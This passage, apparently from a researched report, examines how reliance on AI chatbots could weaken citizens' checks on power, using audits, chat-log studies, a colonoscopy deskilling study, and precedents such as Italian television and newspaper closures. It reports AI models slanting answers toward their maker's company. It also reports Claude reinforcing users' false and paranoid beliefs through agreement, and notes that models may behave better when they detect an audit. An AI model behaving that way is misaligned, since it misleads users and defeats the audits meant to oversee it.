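Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar bias with a different method. They told models that a user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards their maker on this question or on a related one about artificial general intelligence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. These results don't contradict the small partiality score for OpenAI, because forecasting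 a market and discussing a scandal are different tasks. Betley and colleagues also warn against using their tests, which they developed mainly on Claude, to rank companies.

Finke and Casper suggest that such a bias could be deliberate, a side effect of training on employees' favourable writing, or a tendency that the model developed by itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models that were told they were a competitor's model came to prefer the competitor's company, even when that company was fictional. Telling a model whose it is may therefore be enough to produce some favouritism, although a preference in such a test is not the same as slanted advice.

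These audits provide some support for Hadshar's concern, but only for one narrow conflict of interest. They do not show whether a model would favour its maker's business partners, or a government that buys its services. If the water company were a large customer of an AI provider, residents could not use these results to judge whether to trust that provider's summary of the contract.

### What audits and disclosure could detect

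A resident can't see most of these biases in a single answer. An auditor can ask the same question many times, change only the company's name, and compare the averages, as Betley and colleagues did. An auditor could also give a model a false identity to see whether its preferences change to match. Sasahara and colleagues suggest testing whether rival models offer independent advice by measuring how often they disagree and comparing that rate with the one expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

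Omissions are harder to catch because changing a name cannot reveal that a model has left out an important clause in a long document. An auditor would need documents whose important contents are already known. Models that can detect a test may also behave better during an audit than in ordinary use.

Companies could disclose the instructions they give their models. Finke and Casper report that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's instructions aimed at sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Publishing instructions would expose such changes, but not a bias a model acquired in training.

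Finke and Casper also propose training models to disclose conflicts of interest, which Claude models already did in a small fraction of their replies. But a general warning may not be very informative. When Betley and colleagues asked about the AI bubble, Claude's replies often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. Even a clear warning might not be enough, since people in the fact-checking experiment mostly recognised a chatbot's political slant and followed its verdicts anyway. An audit would be more useful to a resident if it showed which way a model leans, by how much, and on what kinds of question.

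## What usage records and surveys show people handing over to AI

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments on skill and persuasion, but records of real conversations show what people choose to ask AI for. On political subjects, they mostly ask for explanations and help with documents, and very rarely for help organising other people. But these records don't show whether users could or would have done the work without AI.

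### Political requests in public chat records

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections dating from 2023 to 2025. A conversation counted as political if at least one of the user's messages concerned real public power, which included elections and wars but also court papers, welfare benefits and complaints to public offices. About 3.9 percent of the conversations met this definition. In the largest collection, elections and voting made up less than 5 percent of political conversations, while government services and policy each made up about 19 percent.

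AI models then sorted nearly 249,000 political messages by what the user wanted:

| What the user wanted | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or editing | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or extracting from a document | 11.8% |
| Expressing or arguing an opinion | 9.4% |
| Help with a public agency or the law, party paperwork, or mobilising others | just over 1% |

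In the water contract example, people use AI to find out what page 212 means and sometimes to write to the council about it. They hardly ever ask it to help gather signatures. Based on these figures, reading and writing seem more at risk than organising if people lose skills by handing work to AI.

The sorting was rough. Human coders and the AI model agreed on the user's purpose for only 64 percent of political messages. A request for help drafting a complaint could be counted as writing or as help with a public agency, so the table doesn't show how many complaints people drafted. A resident's request for a street meeting agenda would not have counted as political if it didn't mention a public body.

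That last gap matters because, as Verba, Schlozman and Brady found, people learn many civic skills at work and in associations. The 96 percent of conversations without political content could therefore affect civic skills more than the political ones do. Zu cites an OpenAI study of ordinary ChatGPT use that classified 49 percent of messages as requests for explanation or advice, 40 percent as requests to complete a task and 11 percent as expression. Some of those tasks were presumably writing the memos and minutes that used to give people practice in civic skills.

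None of the three collections is a representative sample of citizens. About three quarters of the conversations come from WildChat, a free public chatbot service whose users agreed to the release of their chats. LMSYS-Chat comes from a website where people compared AI models in the spring and summer of 2023. ShareChat contains conversations that users made public through a link. Political content appeared in 3.3 percent of WildChat conversations, 3.9 percent of LMSYS-Chat and 18.7 percent of ShareChat, so the overall figure depends heavily on each collection's share of the total. People with serious grievances against their employer or government may well have avoided a service that publishes chats.

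The 3.9 percent figure is probably also somewhat too high. In a test set of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected 355 of the 1,543 that the model labelled political, and found only 99 political messages that it missed.

Zu found that longer conversations were more often political. In WildChat, the share rose from 2.6 percent of conversations with one user message to 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people work through political problems with AI instead of just looking things up. But longer conversations also have more chances to touch on politics, which is enough to explain the increase. If each of eleven messages independently had a 2.6 percent chance of being political, about 25 percent of such conversations would count as political, twice the share Zu found.

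### When the 2024 election was called

Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November. Among political conversations in the United States, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points after the call, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Outside the United States, both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

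Position-taking also rose by about 8.5 points in American conversations about political topics other than the election. Politics came up more often too, by 3.9 points in the United States and 1.0 elsewhere, although the size of this increase depends on how one counts political messages.

Zu's method assumes that nothing else changed at the same moment. The comparison with other countries makes a software or classification fault an unlikely cause. The exact timing is less certain, because Zu still found an increase after moving the cutoff six hours earlier. Results had been coming in all night, and many users probably knew who was winning before the official call.

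This is one event on one service, and Zu didn't analyse the chatbots' replies. Still, it suggests that people bring more of their own judgements to AI when the political stakes become obvious. A slanted model could do more harm then than in an ordinary week, because more of its users would be deciding what to think of the people in power.

### Conversations that could mislead users

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated risk rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

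About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, and fewer showed severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would still mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

The rate varied widely by subject. Conversations about software made up roughly 40 percent of the total, and fewer than 1 percent of them had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 5 percent for society and culture, the category closest to politics, and about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle.

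When Claude contributed to distorted beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what users already thought, and only rarely by making things up. Some users became increasingly certain that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were plotting against them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to pass moral judgement on public figures and institutions, and seldom questioned its verdicts. Claude might similarly encourage a resident who suspected the water company of targeting her personally. She would then take a false accusation to the council, which could make the real problem with the rates harder to raise.

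Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may not return to the chat to say so.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose partly because people were talking more about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

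The cause of the increase is uncertain. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, and the kind of conversation they rate may also have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and emotional conversations become a larger share of what they rate. The trend therefore doesn't establish that Claude was having a worse effect on its users.

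Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to others. Ratings were lower only where a user seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or judgement and regretted it. Users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know it was false. This is a problem for any provider that trains its models on user ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will like. It neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers on prompts designed to invite them.

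Sharma, who led the study, and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had earlier co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that AI could take away people's influence. These backgrounds could have affected the study in opposite directions.

A bigger limitation is that Claude models rated the conversations. More than 95 percent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Outsiders can't rate the same conversations because they are private. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the models, so other providers could repeat the study on their own users, but the public would still have to rely on each company's account of its own product's effects.

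### Doctors with and without AI

Chat records can't show whether people get worse at working without AI, but hospital records can come closer because doctors may use AI for some patients and not for others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

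In the three months before AI software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Chance would not readily explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends. Zhou adds that the clinics may not have assigned all the later patients at random to an examination without AI, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later group also had more men, but men are more likely to have adenomas, so this can't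 explain the decline.

The results of examinations with AI are also inconclusive. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, doctors using the software in the same period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was no better than their earlier rate without it, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the software made up for only part of that.

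A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Its rates count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

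| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group of doctors did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. For the less experienced doctors, this is weak evidence that they kept their skills, because their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and the extra practice could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The evidence for the experienced doctors is stronger, though it doesn't rule out a small loss.

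Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary. The nearest civic equivalent is probably a reporter who reads contracts, since she also searches a lot of material for something rare. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, she would be at more risk of missing a clause while she used AI for some contracts and read others alone, but she would recover after her newspaper cancelled its AI subscription.

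### What surveys add

Chat records cover only people who use AI, whereas surveys can also include people who don't. Zu cites a Pew Research Center survey from October 2025 in which only a small minority of Americans reported using chatbots for news or political information. Zu also cites a chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which found that chatbot use for news varies between countries and is largely practical. A provider's slant can reach people who never consult its model only indirectly, such as through a journalist or neighbour who does.

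How much users trust AI and whether they check its answers are harder to measure. A transcript doesn't show whether a user later compared the AI's summary of a contract with the contract itself. Survey respondents may not remember whether they usually check, or may want to seem careful. What people say about trust is also an unreliable guide to what they do, since most participants in the fact-checking experiment followed chatbots whose slant they had recognised. A better measure of checking would be how often users open the original document, especially when a researcher has put an error in the summary.

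People's accounts of their own decline need similar care. Some Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues wrote things like "I can't think for myself". Such statements, like survey answers that AI has made someone's thinking less critical, reflect how people experience their reliance on AI but don't measure what they can do without it. People may also be wrong about the cause. About one in 300 of the conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and a personal crisis can make it hard to think clearly with or without a chatbot. Other people may have lost a skill and not notice until they need it.

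### Whether AI replaces a skill or enables a complaint

A chat may look the same whether the chatbot replaced the user's own work or helped her do something she would not have done at all. Suppose an eastern resident asks a chatbot to draft a complaint about her water bill. She has lost some practice if she would otherwise have written it herself, but if she would have given up, the council receives an additional complaint and she may learn something about how to make one. Zu writes that such requests might otherwise have gone to a search engine, an agency's website, a human helper or "nowhere at all".

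AI probably enables some complaints. Zu cites research showing that paperwork and confusing rules deter people from claiming benefits or contesting decisions, especially people with few resources. Political content was also more common in WildChat conversations from unfree countries (4.0 percent) than from free ones (3.1 percent). It was highest in Sub-Saharan Africa, at 5.8 percent, compared with 2.3 percent in North America. Zu suggests that people may be using AI in place of information that is scarce, censored or distrusted. But people in poorer or less free countries who find such a service may also be unusually interested in politics.

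Many early chatbot users were probably comfortable with computers and writing, and may have been quite capable of drafting a letter themselves. If so, the existing usage records would show AI replacing work people could do themselves more often than it does among people who struggle with official language.

Public offices hold some of the data needed to tell whether AI leads to new complaints or replaces unaided writing in complaints people would have made anyway. Suppose a city used to receive 100 complaints a year, all written without AI, and now receives 160, of which 120 were drafted with AI. If nothing else affected the number of complaints, AI enabled 60 new ones and replaced unaided writing in another 60. The AI provider's records would show the 120 drafted with AI, but not how many of them were new.

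In practice, other things usually change too. A rise in water bills, for example, would produce more complaints whether or not residents had AI. Researchers could account for this by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen households and comparing how often they complain with how often other households do. They would need to include households that file no complaints, since AI might lead some of them to start. They could also ask everyone who complains whether they have done so before. A large share of first-time complainants would suggest that AI was helping people complain who otherwise wouldn't, though it wouldn't prove it.

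Counting complaints would not measure how the assistant affects residents' skills. To measure that, researchers would have to withdraw the assistant after some months and have both groups write about a new problem unaided. They should also check whether the earlier drafts said what the residents meant, and whether the residents could answer the council's questions about them. Someone who had never complained before might do better than she would have without AI, while a neighbour who used to write her own letters might do worse. Averaging their results would hide both changes, so the researchers would have to record beforehand who could already write a complaint.

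## Statistical studies of earlier technologies and dominant businesses

People have used AI chatbots widely for only about four years, so nobody can yet measure how growing up with them affects adult citizens. Economists and political scientists have had decades to study the effects of television, newspaper closures, chain stores, calculators and oil revenue. Each case tests part of the path from AI dependence to weaker checks on power, and commercial television in Italy tests the most. Television and oil were not distributed at random, so the reliability of the findings depends largely on how researchers separated their effects from other differences between places.

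### Berlusconi's television channels

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi got around the limit by having stations in different areas show the same programmes at the same time. He launched Canale 5 in 1980 and had bought two rival networks by 1984. In October 1984, judges in three cities ordered his transmitters confiscated, but the government of Bettino Craxi, his political sponsor, lifted the restriction by emergency decree. His company, later called Mediaset, reached about half of Italians with a good signal in 1985 and 98 percent by the end of 1990. In December 1993 he announced a party, Forza Italia, and three months later his coalition won the national election.

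*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) examines whether places that received Silvio Berlusconi's television channels earlier voted for him more. The channels carried almost no politics in their early years. Light entertainment and films filled 90 percent of their airtime between 1983 and 1987, while RAI, the state broadcaster, gave more than half of its airtime to news and educational programmes. Berlusconi's channels had no newscasts until 1991. Slanted news in that period therefore could not explain any effect of the extra years of viewing on votes.

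### How signal reach separated cause from coincidence

Mediaset's channels reached large and prosperous places first, and those places might have liked Berlusconi anyway, so comparing towns with and without Mediaset would have been misleading. Durante and colleagues addressed this problem by using differences in reception caused by Italy's mountains. They used the location, height and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset operated in 1985 to calculate how strong a signal reached each of about 8,100 municipalities, and how strong it would have been without mountains or other obstacles.

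Suppose two villages are equally far from the same transmitter, but one is behind a ridge. Without the ridge they would receive the same signal, so the difference between their real signals has nothing to do with where anyone chose to put the transmitter. The statistical model has this form:

Vote share = β × real signal + γ × unobstructed signal + other factors + error

β is the change in Forza Italia's vote share associated with a stronger real signal, among places with the same unobstructed signal. The model also controls for other factors, including altitude, ruggedness, income and schooling. It compares municipalities only with others in the same electoral district and the same local labour market, both of which are small areas.

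In the 2018 version of the paper, Durante and colleagues report that across the whole country, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with a Forza Italia vote share 3.7 percentage points higher in 1994, after adjusting for terrain. When they compared places only within the same small areas, the gap was 0.9 points, or 0.85 after adjusting for income and schooling. Most of the national gap must therefore have come from other differences between regions.

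They ran several checks on the remaining gap. Signal strength did not predict how the same places had voted between 1976 and 1992, before Forza Italia existed. The gap was about the same in towns of under 10,000 people, which were too small for a broadcaster to target. It was 0.6 to 0.8 points between neighbouring municipalities that would have had similar signals without obstructions, but only one of which had good reception. Even within the small areas, a stronger signal went with higher income and more schooling, so they adjusted for both, but it could also go with something nobody measured.

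Forza Italia's advantage of 0.7 to 1.0 points lasted through five elections and disappeared in 2013. That year, the Five Star Movement, a new populist party that was very critical of Berlusconi, did about half a point better in the same places.

These effects are small, but they come from only a few extra years of access, since nearly all Italians had the channels by 1990. Durante and colleagues estimate that without any entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have lost about 1.5 points in 1994 and its coalition would have lost 18 seats. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every year of access had the same effect and treats one standard deviation of signal strength as equal to three extra years.

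### What happened to children and to older viewers

The effect on voting came almost entirely from people who were under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the ages at which Italians watched the most television. In surveys, a stronger signal raised the chance of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 points in the younger group and 9.8 points in the older one.

People who were children at the time also did worse on skill tests as adults and took less part in public life. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

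| Outcome for people under 10 in 1985 | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy score (average 253) | −16.8 | −31.7 to −2.0 |
| Literacy score (average 256) | −12.6 | −27.0 to 1.9 |
| Interested in politics | −14.7 percentage points | −24.1 to −5.3 |
| Member of a voluntary association | −10.5 percentage points | −20.1 to −0.9 |

The intervals are wide, and the one for literacy includes zero. Military records on 1.36 million conscripts give a more precise result for men. Conscripts from places with a stronger signal scored very slightly lower on a test of general intelligence, and the share who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent.

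People who were older than 10 when the channels arrived showed no clear decline on any of these measures. If television caused the declines, it stopped children from acquiring skills rather than making adults lose them. The fall in association membership matters most for citizens' checks on power, because Verba, Schlozman and Brady found that associations are one of the places where people learn to run meetings and organise others.

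Older viewers kept their skills but formed a habit of watching Mediaset. The newscasts it introduced in 1991 strongly favoured Berlusconi. Among people who had been at least 55 in 1985, those with a stronger early signal were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset's channels. This is evidence of steering, and it resembles the "invest then harvest" pattern of lock-in. Viewers chose the channels for entertainment, and the owner acquired a political interest only after they had formed the habit. An audit in 1985 would have found hardly any political content to object to.

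The evidence on age groups is weaker than the evidence on votes by municipality. Durante and colleagues compared survey respondents within the same province, and a typical province is four to six times larger than the areas in their main comparison, so a coincidental result is more likely. They had no records of who watched, and they matched people to the 1985 signal in the place where they lived when surveyed, sometimes decades later, so anyone who had moved may have been matched to the wrong signal.

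No one measured both skills and votes in the same people, either. Durante and colleagues infer the connection because the parties that gained most from Mediaset also did worst among educated and civically active voters. They also found that Forza Italia wrote simpler manifestos than its rivals and that Berlusconi used more common words on television. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) quotes Durante as calling such accessible language potentially very powerful. But plain language also helps citizens understand what a politician proposes, so preferring it is not in itself a loss of judgement.

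It is also unclear whether voters became worse at restraining power. Turnout did not fall in any of the six elections. Early viewers did not generally think better of Berlusconi, and they were more likely to agree that politicians only want people's votes. That suspicion could strengthen a check on power as easily as weaken it. The study shows that a medium can change civic engagement and votes. But a vote for a populist party is a choice between candidates, and nobody tested whether these voters were slower to notice or punish an abuse of power.

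Durante and colleagues cite Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), who found that, by contrast, the arrival of television in the United States in the 1950s slightly raised children's test scores. Content may explain the difference, since educational programmes can help children learn while light entertainment may take time away from reading. Tesei, in Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump*, warns that Italy in the 1980s was very different from Britain or the United States today, and that phones and social media have since changed how people get information.

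### Newspapers and the loss of a watchdog

When a local newspaper closes, its readers lose the reporter who read contracts for them, but their own ability to read a contract is unchanged. Studies of newspapers therefore measure the loss of a monitoring body and provide little evidence about personal skill.

*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg 2010) measures how well newspaper markets fit the districts of the US House of Representatives. A newspaper has more reason to cover a representative if most of its readers live in that representative's district than if they are spread over six districts. To calculate a district's fit, each newspaper's share of sales in the district is multiplied by the share of its readers who live there, and the results are added up. If one newspaper has 80 percent of the sales in a district and half of its readers live there, and another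 has 20 percent of the sales and a tenth of its readers live there, the fit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

This measure helps because newspapers and district boundaries mostly developed separately. Directly comparing politicians who get heavy and light coverage would prove little, because hard-working representatives make more news. The fit between newspapers and districts is not entirely accidental, though. It is often poor in big cities, especially on state borders, and in areas with heavily manipulated district boundaries, according to *Information and accountability*, a Harvard blog post about the paper. These places may also differ in other ways.

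Where newspaper markets fit congressional districts poorly, the press covered representatives less, and voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. The representatives also did less for their districts. They testified less often at congressional hearings and broke with their party less often, and their districts received less federal spending. No other study here traces a check all the way from what citizens know to what politicians do. Television did not make up for poor newspaper coverage. According to the University of Chicago's summary (2010), the fit between districts and television markets had none of these effects.

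*Broadcast consolidation and legislator deviation* objects that research of this kind does not test whether politicians act against what their constituents say they want. A representative who always votes with his party may be doing what his district prefers. The objection is weaker for hearings and federal spending, since few districts want a representative who does less for them.

*Financing dies in darkness* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that after a newspaper closed, the interest rate on local government bonds rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which added about $650,000 to the cost of a bond issue. Local governments also paid higher wages, ran larger deficits and more often sold bonds through private negotiation, which can cost more than inviting competing bids.

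Newspapers tend to close in places that are already in decline, and lenders might charge those places more anyway. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs*, by Rebuild Local News, an advocacy group for local journalism, describes two ways Gao and colleagues addressed this problem. They compared counties that lost a newspaper with similar neighbouring counties that had not, and found that borrowing costs did not rise in the neighbouring counties. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. It reached different areas at different times for reasons that had little to do with local government finances, so the researchers could use it to estimate the effect of closures that were not caused by a bad local budget.

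Interest rates reflect what lenders expect, and lenders may overreact to losing a newspaper as a source of information. But government wages and deficits also rose after newspapers closed, which suggests that governments did behave differently. According to Brookings' *How closures of local newspaper increase local government borrowing costs* (2018), newspapers mattered most in states with poor governance, and online media did not adequately replace them. That finding predates AI chatbots, which can process documents but need someone to provide a recording of a council meeting.

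*Do Newspapers Matter?* (Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido, 2013) examines elections after the *Cincinnati Post* closed at the end of 2007. The *Post* sold only 27,000 copies, and the larger *Cincinnati Enquirer* survived. The study compares Kentucky suburbs that had relied heavily on the *Post* with others that had relied on it less. In the first group, fewer people ran for local office the next year, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. Turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects had faded.

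A business agreement between the two papers had fixed the closing date 30 years earlier, so a sudden fall in local interest in politics can't have determined when the *Post* closed. The study's main weakness is that it covers only one closure and a small number of suburbs, and it describes its estimates as statistically imprecise.

The Cincinnati result bears on citizens' ability to act together as well as their ability to notice problems, because angry residents have fewer people to organise behind when fewer candidates run. It also suggests that a rival supplier may not quickly fill the gap left by another, since political participation fell even though the *Enquirer* increased its coverage of the *Post*'s old strongholds, at least for a time.

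### Walmart and community life

Dominant businesses such as chain stores might weaken citizens' ability to act together even if they don't affect the news. If a large store drives independent shops out of business, the town loses some shopkeepers and perhaps the accountants and lawyers who worked for them. These people often chair local associations or raise money for them.

*Wal-Mart and Social Capital* (Goetz and Rupasingha, 2006) examined whether the presence of Walmart stores in US counties was related to social capital, the networks and shared habits that help people cooperate. The study measured social capital with an index based on the number of local associations and non-profit organisations, voter turnout and census response rates. Counties that had more Walmart stores at the start of the 1990s, or gained more during the decade, ended up with less social capital after adjustment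 for other county characteristics.

In *Does Wal-Mart reduce social capital?*, Carden, Courtemanche and Meiners (2009) disagreed. They looked at many separate measures of how people socialise and take part in community life and found no consistent sign of harm.

Part of the disagreement is about cause. Walmart often chose to build in places where the population and economy were already changing, and those changes could also affect associations. Researchers have no ridge or expiry date to help them separate a store's effect from Walmart's reasons for building it there, so their results depend heavily on which adjustments they make.

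The two teams also measured different things. The number of associations can fall while just as many people take part. If ten clubs with 30 members each merge into five clubs with 60, an index that counts associations falls by half, while a survey still finds 300 members. Both results could matter for civic skill. The same number of people attend meetings, but the town now has five treasurers instead of ten, so fewer people learn to run a club.

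The evidence on Walmart is too mixed to show that a dominant business weakens collective action, but it does suggest that studies of AI should measure how many people write the minutes, prepare the accounts or set the agenda of their associations themselves. A survey that only counts members could miss a fall in that number.

### Calculators

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (Ellington, 2003) combined the results of 54 studies that compared school students who used calculators in mathematics lessons with students who did not. When calculators were part of both teaching and testing, students who used them got better at calculation and problem solving. Students who used calculators also had a better attitude to mathematics.

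Exams taken without calculators test lasting skill. On these exams, Ellington found gains in some skills and no clear difference in others, but no case in which calculators had held back the development of mathematical skills. Bastani and colleagues did find such harm from unrestricted GPT-4.

Teaching conditions probably explain some of the difference. The benefits were most reliable where teachers built calculators into lessons, and students in ordinary schools still learned arithmetic by hand. An earlier meta-analysis of 79 studies by Hembree and Dessart (1986) found generally good results, except that sustained calculator use seemed to hinder average students in fourth grade. Fourth graders are about nine or ten and still learning basic arithmetic, so, as with Italian television, the harm appeared in children who had not yet acquired the skill.

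Ellington called for more research on whether students keep their skills after the lessons end, so her results can't settle whether skills are lost in the long term. AI can also take over the reasoning that a calculator leaves to its user, as the Stimson Center paper argued, and adults who use it for a water contract have no teacher to make them practice without it. The calculator studies are therefore good evidence that delegating a task doesn't always destroy a skill, but weaker evidence that adults will keep their skills without working to preserve them.

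### Oil revenue

Studies of oil revenue test a different part of the worry, that citizens could lose the leverage they have because governments need their taxes. The "intelligence curse" theory, that AI revenue could free states from needing their people, depends on comparing AI revenue with oil revenue.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after he adjusted for income, religion and other factors, and this was true outside the Middle East as well. He found at least some support for three explanations:

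- A government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, so they demand less say in return. It may also use the money to keep independent groups from forming.
- It can pay for larger security forces to suppress opposition.
- Oil can make a country rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs, or giving them the education, that elsewhere helped them to organise.

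The last explanation connects citizens' leverage with their capacity to act. An oil state may face less pressure from its people both because it does not need them and because its economy never gave them the skills to apply pressure.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that comparing countries with one another mixes the effect of oil with the effects of their other differences. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but it was already a monarchy without elections when it began exporting oil. They collected data going back to the nineteenth century and tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

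Following one country over time controls for fixed traits such as geography, but it can hide democratic progress that the country would have made without oil. Suppose an oil state scores 2 out of 10 for democracy throughout, while similar neighbours without oil rise from 2 to 6. The oil state's own history shows no decline, although oil may have prevented it from making the same four-point gain. Haber and Menaldo recognised this problem and compared resource-rich countries with how they might have developed without the resources, but the result depends on the choice of comparison countries and years.

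Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect that money themselves. If nationalisation explains the change, valuable resources weaken citizens' leverage when the state controls the income.

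That condition matters for AI because private companies earn most of the revenue from AI models. A state that wanted to live on that revenue would first have to tax or take over those companies, and a country without a major provider might collect very little. The studies also mainly explain why autocracies last, and provide less evidence on whether an established democracy would decay. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. On the other hand, oil replaced only tax revenue. Oil states still need soldiers, police and clerks, so none of them shows what happens when a government can replace those workers too.

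### How closely AI resembles these precedents

AI covers a wider range of tasks than any of these technologies. Someone who stopped doing long division by hand still practised reading and argument, but a person can leave all three to one AI assistant. This breadth also gives AI more ways to help, since the same chatbot can teach arithmetic and explain a council budget.

Mediaset broadcast the same programme to everyone, whereas a chatbot replies to each user individually. Personal dialogue can persuade more effectively, as the experiments with debaters suggested, or allow more patient teaching. Its effects are also harder to study, because no archive records what chatbots told millions of people in private, whereas Durante and colleagues could reconstruct what Mediaset had shown from television schedules in a newspaper archive.

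The rapid spread of chatbots makes good comparisons harder to find. Mediaset took about ten years to cover Italy, so researchers could compare areas that received it early with areas that received it late. Chatbots became available almost everywhere with an internet connection within months, leaving few similar places without them to use for comparison. Losses among children like those in Italy still could not show up in national elections until about 2031, when a child who was nine at ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 will turn 18.

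Competition is the clearest point in AI's favour. Berlusconi owned all three large private networks, and the other private channels together had less than 5 percent of the audience. By contrast, people who suspect their chatbot is slanted can try several well-known rivals. But competing providers could still take readers and revenue from the same local newspaper.

| Precedent | Link to weaker checks | What makes the comparison with AI stronger | What makes it weaker |
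|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial television in Italy | Supports skill loss in children and steering of older viewers; turnout did not fall | Personal dialogue may persuade more than broadcasts; a provider can win users before it acquires a political interest | Several providers compete; AI can teach as well as entertain |
| Newspaper coverage and closures | Supports weaker noticing and less pressure on officials, without personal skill loss | AI could draw readers and advertising away from newsrooms faster than Craigslist did | AI can help the remaining reporters and residents to read public documents |
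| Walmart | Disputed evidence of less acting together | AI can take over the work of many local professions and volunteers at once | AI can also help small businesses and associations to survive |
| Calculators | Evidence against skill loss where teachers control use | Schools can decide when students use either tool | AI covers far more tasks, and most adults use it without a teacher |
| Oil revenue | Disputed evidence of less leverage, mostly in autocracies | AI could replace workers and soldiers as well as taxes, possibly faster than institutions can adapt | Competing private companies earn the revenue, and states must tax or seize it |

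## Case histories of dependence on a few suppliers

A case history can show that a mechanism is possible and how it works, but not how often it occurs. Famous cases are also a skewed sample, because a case becomes famous only if somebody notices it and objects. If a payment company dropped a small campaign group and nobody reported it, no historian would write about it. These cases therefore probably make the public look more alert than it usually is.

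Unlike most statistics, a case history can show who made a decision and under what pressure. A supplier with few competitors may serve a government, resist it or act in its own interest, and citizens need a different response to each.

### The Grange and the railways

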